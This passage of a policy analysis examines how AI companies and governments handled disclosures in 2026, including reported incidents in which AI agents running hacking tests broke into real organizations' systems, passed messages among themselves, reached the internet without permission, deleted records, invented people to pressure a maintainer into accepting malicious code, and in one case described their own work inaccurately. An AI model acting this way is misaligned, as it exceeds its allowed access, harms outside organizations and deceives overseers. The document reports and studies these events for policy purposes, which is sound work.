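Interference could also hurt a company. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If they also supervise the testers, the officials who request restrictions will have authority over the people who judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need them. A company that the White House dislikes would then have reason to doubt a bad result. The public would also have reason to distrust the tests when a model does well.

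Publishing nothing makes this worse, because outsiders had no government report to check when Anthropic said in June that CAISI's researchers had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Without published results, outsiders also lack the best evidence on whether officials respond to what a model can do or to what its developer discloses. If CAISI published comparable hacking scores for GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and Google's models, anyone could see whether officials had treated similar models alike.

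### How secrecy changes a company's choice

Biden's 2023 reporting requirement depended on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Developers could tell whether the rule applied to them, and publishing findings about a model's behavior wouldn't change that. In late 2026, a developer can't be sure whether a model will face federal review, or whether publishing such findings will affect that.

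Suppose a company finds that its new model breaks into a simulated network in three of ten attempts. If the government had announced that it reviews models that succeed at least five times, the company could publish its result without worrying about triggering a review. If the threshold were secret, the company wouldn't know whether three successes were too many. It would have to treat every unflattering result as a possible cause of delay, including results that officials would have ignored.

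Withholding the result might not help. If the National Security Agency runs its own tests on the model and ignores system cards, it will discover the same ability anyway. But the company doesn't know how much weight officials give to published findings, and this secrecy can discourage publication even if no official ever uses a report against its author.

Under the framework, a company can reduce this uncertainty by asking the government privately before release. It may learn whether its model is covered, and it can still decide afterwards what to tell the public. If it publishes first, it learns nothing about the threshold and cannot take the finding back. Developers therefore have a reason to brief officials early and be more careful in public. Asking privately helps large companies most, because they already know which officials to contact.

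Misbehavior findings are especially hard to judge. The order's threshold does not cover them, but officials who use a vague standard such as "national security risks" could decide that a model's escape from a test environment qualifies. In July, before the framework was finished, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to publish about such escapes.

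## What followed the reports of escaped models and withheld releases?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during testing. In September, OpenAI also withheld a new model because of how it behaved. No binding federal restriction is known to have followed, although the break-ins did more harm to outsiders than the gap in Fable 5's safeguards that had led to export controls in June. State attorneys general demanded answers, members of Congress wrote letters and bills, and the White House eventually agreed on voluntary commitments with the companies.

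### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion into part of its production systems earlier that week. An autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Axios noted that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible.

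OpenAI found out three days later. A security alert on July 19 led its staff to unusual activity on their systems, and the next day they connected that activity to Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company told Hugging Face and publicly claimed responsibility on July 21.

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. Staying silent would have been risky because Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and either it or the FBI might have traced them to OpenAI. Officials would have known about the intrusion without OpenAI's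 post, though perhaps not whose models were behind it.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They searched other people's systems for answers. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks the agents had discussed with one another were among those 198. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical.

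Federal review had not prevented any of this. Officials had cleared Sol for a broad launch on July 7, only days before the break-in. But they had been reviewing a product that OpenAI wanted to sell, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was one it did not plan to sell. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, recommended clarifying that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

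OpenAI's July post was preliminary, and other AI executives soon demanded more information. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a round table that week. The full account on August 26 was more embarrassing. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it now uses, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

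People with opposite aims found support in the incident. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wanted safety testing and disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought defenders needed models with fewer restrictions. Analyzing an attack looks so much like preparing one that closed American models tend to refuse, so his staff had used an open Chinese model. This reaction fits well with Birkland's idea of large events as symbols.

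### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

Anthropic's July 30 report was the clearest case that summer of a company volunteering bad news, though OpenAI's disclosure helped prompt it. Anthropic wrote that the two affected organizations it had reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest break-in dated from April. The public might never have found out if the company had kept quiet.

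The damage was smaller than at Hugging Face. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data. It identified the company as real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real.

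In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the problem was mainly how people had set up the tests, since they had told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. If so, better-run tests would largely solve the problem.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now said that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and that they pursued tasks recklessly. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos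 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

The assessment also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records during its attack, which the July post had not mentioned, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been involved in a fourth incident in January. Anthropic's first search had missed that incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

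Anthropic explained that its early analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a reasonable excuse, but as a result the first report, published in July while the incidents were still news, understated how badly the models had behaved. Anyone in government who read only that report would have had less reason to worry about the models themselves.

### Meta's hack and the British test

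Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published in The Information, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and changed its internal systems, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta issued its own statement on August 5, after that story, according to Shepparton News.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that the statement blamed Irregular, an outside testing company, for a configuration error that accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models got out, and had known about those incidents since July 27 at the latest, so Meta may already have been investigating when reporters got the story. Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), written for the Associated Press, noted that Meta promised to publish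 a report once it finished investigating.

The incident casts doubt on Meta's July assurance that Muse Spark 1.1 was within safe margins. Breaking into one company doesn't prove a model has exceptional hacking ability, but a review that relied on Meta's own description of its model would have missed this behavior.

On July 28 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. It published its *Incident Report* on August 4. AISI had run the same kind of challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

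In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that the agent had sometimes come close to causing it.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so no model had escaped. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which gave the agent the false impression that it had to go beyond the scope of the test to succeed. AISI accepted part of the blame and tightened its own rules on internet access and monitoring. Anthropic told the AP it was grateful for the work, and OpenAI stressed that the conditions did not resemble ordinary use.

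In October, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that when it replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", much harsher language than the company had used in July about its own tests.

### State attorneys general go after OpenAI

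State officials were the first to use legal powers. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states had written to the company. Bird accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", although the company had published its account of the intrusion on July 21. In the letter, she cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had taken a week to notice its agent's activity. OpenAI had said in its July post that its security team discovered the activity internally, but not how long that took.

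Alabama went further on August 24, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the investigation concerned OpenAI's lack of oversight and safeguards. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) said Marshall was looking for violations of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and took the case as a sign that states were moving ahead of the federal government.

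In the subpoena, Alabama Attorney General Marshall defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include everything OpenAI described in its blog post about the incident. This is the most direct evidence from that summer that officials will use a company's disclosure against it. Marshall could have started from Hugging Face's post or press reports instead, but neither would have contained an admission by OpenAI.

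The law investigators use also affects how much a company risks by publishing an incident report. A deceptive practices case usually depends on whether a company misled the public, so investigators can compare its past assurances with what it later admits. A company that has boasted about its safety therefore has more to lose from publishing a report than one that has promised little. Two days after the subpoena, OpenAI published a report admitting that it had missed warning signs in May. It had promised that report in July, and there is no sign that it removed the awkward parts.

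Bird and her colleagues sent their letter to OpenAI but not to Anthropic, which had voluntarily disclosed its incidents four days before their announcement. Officials may have been more lenient toward a company that had found its own problem. But OpenAI's agents had done more damage, to a well-known company that had complained publicly, and four days is very little time to organize 15 states.

### Letters and bills in Congress

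On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, sent Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg 18 sets of questions and asked for answers within a month (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She wanted a timeline, transcripts of the tests, and the names of people who could approve testing a model with fewer safeguards. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency. She had to ask because, as Covino and colleagues pointed out, no federal rule required companies to report incidents involving their internal models.

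Blunt Rochester thanked Meta for sharing its preliminary findings and argued in the same letter that Congress could not wait for a worse incident before setting standards for testing, containment and disclosure. With reports from all three companies, she could describe a pattern across the industry, which made her argument stronger than any single report would have.

By early August, two bipartisan pairs of House members had introduced relevant bills, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems.

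The words "internal use" would have mattered in July, because the main model in the Hugging Face break-in existed only inside OpenAI. But the power in the Frontier Act would apply only to an imminent catastrophe, and these break-ins probably fell well short of that. The sponsors may have been working on both bills before the incidents, so the timing is weak evidence that the reports led to the bills.

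By September, members of the House were begging the speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also mentions a harsher proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Neither the Frontier Act nor the other proposals are known to have become law by early December.

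### Astra and the calls for a slower pace

In June, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below its "Critical" level of cyber risk. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, some safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached that level. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that its coming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". It had paused some training that month, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

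This was at least as alarming as what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview in April, but it caused less visible commotion in Washington, possibly because the government's secret review framework was ready by August 3. OpenAI could take Astra to officials, and they could ask for changes without anyone outside knowing. So the lack of a public order doesn't show that officials ignored the warning.

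On July 28, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary. On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace development and warning that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Three other AI company leaders responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct.

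Unlike the July reports, these statements were policy positions and contained no new test results. They also came with conditions. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in 2025, and the agreement among four competing companies had not changed his mind.

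OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models later that month, after disclosing that its agents had again exceeded their instructions. This time they had accessed government websites without authorization, according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). On September 28 the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal first reported the delay.

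OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model might do without being asked, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April mainly because of what people could do with it. No agency is known to have ordered OpenAI's delay, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by November.

### From "hoax" to an accord

President Trump at first dismissed the September warnings. On September 14, two days after the four companies' statements, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But on September 29, the day after OpenAI delayed its model, AI executives met Trump in Washington, and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

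The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. On October 4 Trump announced that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the government's work on AI, according to the Washington Examiner. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, later set deadlines for the accord. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, The Jerusalem Post reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

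These commitments are better suited than an export control to dealing with the kind of failure that caused the summer's incidents. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests, or why Anthropic and Meta had not checked that Irregular's test environment was sealed. But companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Gabriel Weil argued in AI Frontiers, the Center for AI Safety's magazine, that organizations paid by developers to check their safety practices have a reason to grade them leniently.

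The accord also seems to suit the companies, which had endorsed oversight by outside evaluators, among other ideas, on September 12. As with the 2023 commitments, officials adopted a remedy that the industry had already proposed, but in 2023 the government was also drafting binding rules. In early November 2026, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

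### Why the government did not repeat what it did in June

Mythos 5 provides the best comparison with June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30 but kept the power to reimpose them. Within five weeks, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had attacked a real company, and a British government institute reported that the model had tried to deceive real people into accepting malicious code. Lutnick is not known to have reimposed the controls, even though the reports concerned the same model from the same company and he had kept the power for such a purpose. An is-informed letter can be private, but a second shutdown would have been hard to hide.

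OpenAI's treatment supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a break-in at an American company, but OpenAI said the incident had not affected the availability of its products. In June, Amazon's much less serious finding had led to the public losing access to Fable 5.

The difference makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who could use a powerful model. It is hard to explain if alarming reports in general invite restrictions, or if the administration was simply looking for chances to punish Anthropic. In June, officials feared that foreign users would get through Fable 5's safeguards. In the July incidents, only the companies and their testers were using the models, so there were no foreign customers to cut off. The government's other concerns that summer were also largely about foreign countries. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions a Senate bill to stop Chinese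 companies from training their models on American ones, as well as reports that the White House was considering a ban on open Chinese models.

The available legal tools probably mattered as well. Export law is well suited to controlling access but not to making a company monitor its tests. But the June letter had covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, so Commerce could have disrupted OpenAI's research with a similar letter. Lack of legal power is therefore only part of the explanation.

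The companies had also left officials with less to demand. Anthropic had resisted the government's request in June, but in July it stopped all its hacking tests a week before it published anything. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model that had led the break-in the same month. If officials respond to whether a problem is under control, a report that includes a remedy should reassure them. The summer's cases fit that idea, but the absence of foreign users could also explain how officials responded.

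It's harder to tell whether the accord headed off a law. The conditions for pre-emption were about right. By September there were bills with sponsors from both parties, and all the leading American developers took part. But Trump was calling the danger a hoax and could have vetoed most bills, so a federal law may not have been very likely. The companies' voluntary steps in August also didn't stop the states, which don't need the president's agreement.

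Politics explains the timing of the accord better than the incident reports do. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in ten weeks before the signing, and the White House did little publicly in the meantime. By mid-September, the midterm elections were less than two months away and legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI would win votes. The public was uneasy before the first report. A survey published in June found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and people in 42 states held 142 protests against data centers on July 18, three days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

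The reports probably still shaped what the White House asked for. Protests about electricity bills and water would not by themselves have led officials to ask for safety teams, auditors and internal controls. Those measures address questions people were asking about the companies' tests, and nobody outside Anthropic could have asked them about its tests if it had not published its findings.

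## Do companies time alarming reports to suit themselves?

Skeptics often accuse AI companies of three things at once: exaggerating how dangerous their models are, publishing true findings on convenient dates, and publishing to get rules that favor them. Any one of these can be true without the others. A company could publish an accurate finding the week before a hearing, or an exaggerated one whenever the model was ready. It could also use accurate reports to lobby for rules that hurt its rivals.

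The accusations also require different evidence. Independent tests can show whether a company exaggerated. Judging timing requires dates and preferably internal messages. Judging whether a company is shaping rules for its own benefit requires comparing the rules it asks for with those that would make it money.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the April announcement of Mythos Preview "obviously self-serving" and noted that few people could check it. A company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable results with a much smaller model and a better harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools.

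But Schneier thought the danger was real. He expected other leading models to be no more than a few months behind, and wrote that this kind of creative, persistent AI could be as dangerous to some people as it was useful to others. He mainly objected that Anthropic presented an industry-wide trend as something special about its own product.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus accused Anthropic's leaders of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began with GPT-2 in 2019, when several of them worked at OpenAI. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and sold Fable 5 in June, which fits the pattern. But a sincerely worried company would also withhold a model, build safeguards and then release it, so the sequence doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincerely worried. The accuracy of the April claims is more informative, and they mostly held up, judging by the number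 of flaws found by late May.

Anthropic could have offered defenders access quietly instead of launching Project Glasswing with so much publicity. The publicity probably helped the company's reputation and sales, but that doesn't make the findings false.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson sympathized with people who call the warnings marketing, but he also found it plausible that Mythos was better at hacking and that the cautious release was justified. He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, and he called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the resulting policies are so good for business. His view is hard to test because a sincere company and a cynical one could publish the same report.

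Amodei answered some of this criticism in August, in a long post on X written after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts (Fortune, 2026). In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but blamed "a crisis of trust" going back decades, and doubted that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause. He also rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign" with a more cheerful message. This explains why he keeps talking about risk, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic overstated any particular finding.

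### Do they want rules that favor them?

When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei replied that Anthropic supported AI startups (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

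By September 2026 critics had a more specific argument. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the leading companies could preserve their lead by negotiating a slowdown. Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere when he called for slower development on September 12, but said the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term."

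The charge of self-interest is hardest for Anthropic to answer when it concerns models that anyone can download, because they compete with the models it sells. In July, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in a dispute over such models, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Amodei responded with a blog post insisting that the company had never called for a ban on them. He called the less capable ones "a public good" but wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including exports of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

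People who fear powerful models and people who want less competition would both support those controls, so a better test of motive is whether a company accepts costs that its rivals avoid. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose led to a federal ban on its products, which is hard to explain as a plan to make money. But that was a contract dispute, and it doesn't show how the company would act if a law it supported proved expensive.

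Another version of the accusation is that companies use distant dangers to distract from present ones. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this argument in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centers, surveillance, military AI or uncontrolled hacking incidents. Her argument may be true of essays about superhuman AI, but it does not explain the July reports, in which OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention to hacking by their own models.

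### Who says the timing is strategic?

According to the same Associated Press story, the companies may have issued their warnings in September because they were pursuing political goals before the midterm elections and preparing to sell shares to the public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had resigned that month and called for a pause in AI development. The companies saw this as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital, according to the story.

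An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply reasonably answers the accusation about timing, since a company that warns constantly will sometimes do so near an election or a share sale. It does little to answer the other two accusations, because a company could spend years exaggerating or lobbying for favorable rules.

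### Do the dates look suspicious?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, the same day that Bessent and Powell warned bank executives about it. Bloomberg reported that the executives were in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents large US banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the Treasury's meeting with the executives "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's earlier talks with the government. If so, the announcement and the meeting had a common cause.

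Officials may also have known the launch date and scheduled their meeting around it to warn the banks promptly. In that case, Anthropic did not time its announcement to suit the meeting. The press first reported the meeting two days later, so the launch got no immediate publicity from it.

Anthropic's planned share sale gave it a clearer motive for timing its reports. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It released Fable 5 eight days later. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within about two weeks, both companies had published warnings, released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's warnings included the paper *When AI builds itself*.

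A powerful new product helps a share sale whether or not it frightens anyone, so the June release needs no special explanation. Outside testers had also spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests the release schedule didn't depend on the filing date. The release was mostly reassuring, since Anthropic told customers that safeguards made the model safe enough to sell. The paper fits the accusation better, because it was alarming and came out within days of the filing, but Anthropic had been publishing similar warnings for years.

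In mid-September, shortly after Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, Olson reported that Anthropic was expected to file publicly as soon as that week, seeking to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic filed on October 26, according to Fortune, more than six weeks after the essay, so the two were not as close together as they would have been had it filed when expected. The essay was also an unlikely way to attract investors, since global markets dipped the Monday after it was published as investors considered how a slowdown would affect economic growth.

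Another possible example is from October, when Anthropic made its public filing and published a harsh assessment of how Mythos 5 had behaved in the British government's tests. Anthropic was responding to new research from the British institute. Securities law also gives a company about to sell shares a strong reason to disclose serious risks, because investors can sue if it hides them. So disclosing bad news before a share sale can be both a legal precaution and good for the company.

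Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says it had learned this only a day earlier, though it may also have wanted to confess before investigators identified the models. Either way, Hugging Face's disclosure largely determined the date, leaving OpenAI little freedom to pick a better one.

OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to search its records, which took about a week, and Anthropic published its own incidents nine days after the post. The timing was also convenient, since a rival had already disclosed something worse. A company trying to use OpenAI's scandal as cover would have acted in much the same way, so the date alone is little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

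News that OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra came out on September 28, the last of these dates and the day before companies signed the White House accord. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI then confirmed it. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately.

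OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so it had to decide at about that time anyway. AP noted that Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference on September 29, while Brockman attended the White House event. Developers at the conference would have wanted to know about the next model, which gave OpenAI another reason to decide that week. We don't know who told the Journal. If OpenAI did, it may have wanted good publicity before the signing, but if someone else did, the company didn't choose the date.

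Company promises and laws also make some reports coincide with other events. Developers have promised governments to publish safety documents with major models, so system cards tend to come out on launch days. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists duties to publish safety frameworks or report privately to regulators under the European Union's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Such a duty may lead a company to report on a date it would not have chosen.

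### Is there any direct evidence?

No known internal message or testimony shows an AI company choosing a publication date to influence officials. The closest thing is a remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the company's 2025 blackmail test was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team member wanted results that would make the risk vivid to people who had never thought about it.

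This is good evidence that at least one person at Anthropic saw the test as a way to influence policy. It supports the claim that the company designs some research to be persuasive. But it doesn't show that Anthropic falsified the result, sought rules that would hurt its competitors or picked a particular week to publish. It is also one employee's description of one experiment. Alabama's investigation of OpenAI could produce better evidence, since investigators can subpoena internal messages that companies would never publish.

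Critics also choose their dates, sometimes openly. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement against Anthropic "ahead of" the company's share sale. The signatories presumably chose the date to get investors' attention, but we would have to judge their criticisms separately.

There is a little evidence about when companies publish safety documents. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document similar to a system card. Google said on April 2, 2025 that more safety information was "forthcoming", but it still had not published a card a week later. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the product. These delays don't fit a strategy of using frightening safety findings to promote a launch. The companies seem to have given releasing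 their products priority over publishing the safety documents.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a larger study, compared the dates of AI incidents with when companies began to disclose AI risks in their filings. It found that companies rarely began to disclose a type of risk after an incident of their own. Instead, disclosures of different risks rose together after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share of companies disclosing any harm from AI grew from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that companies often react to the same outside events, so several may start warning at once without coordinating or choosing the moment.

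The study also shows how hard it is to identify causes from dates. Similar incidents at other companies had preceded 98% of the new disclosures, but such incidents were so common that almost any disclosure would have followed one. The figure therefore doesn't prove that companies learn from one another's mistakes. The same problem arises when critics compare the dates of alarming reports with those of political events.

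### How often would dates match by chance?

Suppose a researcher lists ten important policy dates in a 180-day period and counts a report as a match if it comes out within three days of one of them. Each policy date then has a seven-day window, made up of the day itself and the three days on either side. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 70 of the 180 days, so a report published on a random day has about a 39% chance of matching.

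Now suppose a company publishes six alarming reports on random days. On average, two or three will match, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. One striking coincidence is therefore almost worthless as evidence. If p is the chance that a single report matches, the chance of five or more matches is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

When p is 39%, this probability is about 4%. Five matches out of six would therefore be some evidence that the company timed its reports to suit itself, though a researcher who checked 25 companies would expect to find about one such case by chance.

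The 4% figure is valid only if the researcher fixes the rules before looking at the reports. A researcher who finds fewer than five matches might be tempted to count dates up to five days apart as a match. The windows could then cover 110 days, so a random report would match 61% of the time, and the chance of five or more matches out of six would rise to about 25%.

The problem is worse if a critic chooses the reports after seeing which ones match. If a company published 20 reports on random days, about eight would match on average, and there is an 85% chance that at least six would. A critic could then write about only six of the matching reports. Readers would see six matches out of six, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a plan even though the dates were random.

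The suspicious dates from 2026 have this problem. They pair company announcements with a bank meeting, a share filing, a notice from a hacked company, a rival's confession and the signing of an accord. In January, nobody would have put all of these on a list of important policy dates. GPT-6.1 was also withheld the day before OpenAI's own conference, so a critic could cite that date as evidence of either political timing or product marketing.

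Some matches in timing would have been very hard to plan. Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing on June 2, the day Trump signed his executive order. After the canceled signing in May, the new date was hard to predict, so Anthropic could hardly have organized weeks of preparation around it.

The calculation also assumes that reports are independent, but those in July weren't. Hugging Face's notice led to OpenAI's admission, which led to Anthropic's review. If one of those dates fell near a political event, the others were more likely to as well. Counting them as three separate coincidences would exaggerate the evidence.

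### What would a sound study need?

To answer this, a researcher would need a complete list of reports, including routine ones, compiled without regard to the timing of political events. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* shows that this kind of work is possible. It examines 375 model releases by four companies from June 2018 to May 2026 to see how often the companies delayed them in Europe and how much regulation contributed. A study of alarming reports could use a similar list to work out when a system card would normally have appeared.

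Someone else should choose the policy dates without knowing when the reports came out. The list should include only events that companies could have known about beforehand, such as a scheduled hearing. Commerce's June 12 letter would not qualify because Anthropic had only hours of warning.

The researcher should also predict the direction of the effect. A company that wants new rules has a reason to publish just before a vote, while one that fears them might wait until afterwards. Counting both as matches makes it too easy to find a pattern. The researcher could also run the same test on routine product announcements, or move every policy date by a month. If the number of matches stays about the same, the original pattern probably isn't evidence that companies time alarming reports to suit themselves.

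The most useful measure would be the delay between a company learning something and publishing it. In July, Anthropic published its report seven days after starting its search. OpenAI took one day to announce that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but about three months to disclose the warning signs that a team had seen in late May. Delays that regularly got longer before important votes and shorter after them would be much stronger evidence of strategic timing than two dates being close together. Outsiders usually can't measure the delay, though, because they rarely know when the company made the discovery.

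A study of published reports alone would miss findings that a company never publishes. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies may hide safety research because it could bring bad publicity or because the improvements it recommends would be expensive. More innocent reasons include lack of time and the risk of helping people misuse a model. A company worried about how officials might react has more to gain from withholding a finding than from moving its release by a week.

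## Why would punishing reports make companies test less and say less?

A company worried about how officials would react to an alarming finding can publish it anyway, keep quiet, or avoid running the test that would produce it. A simple model shows when each choice harms the company least.

### When silence costs less than disclosure

Suppose a company has found something alarming about its own AI model. It will disclose the finding if

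pR − B < q(R + F)

The left side is the expected loss from disclosure. R is the company's loss from a restriction, p is the chance that disclosure brings one, and B is the benefit of disclosure, such as more trust from officials and customers. The right side is the expected loss from silence, where q is the chance that the finding comes out anyway, perhaps through a leak or a government tester, and F is the extra penalty for having hidden it.

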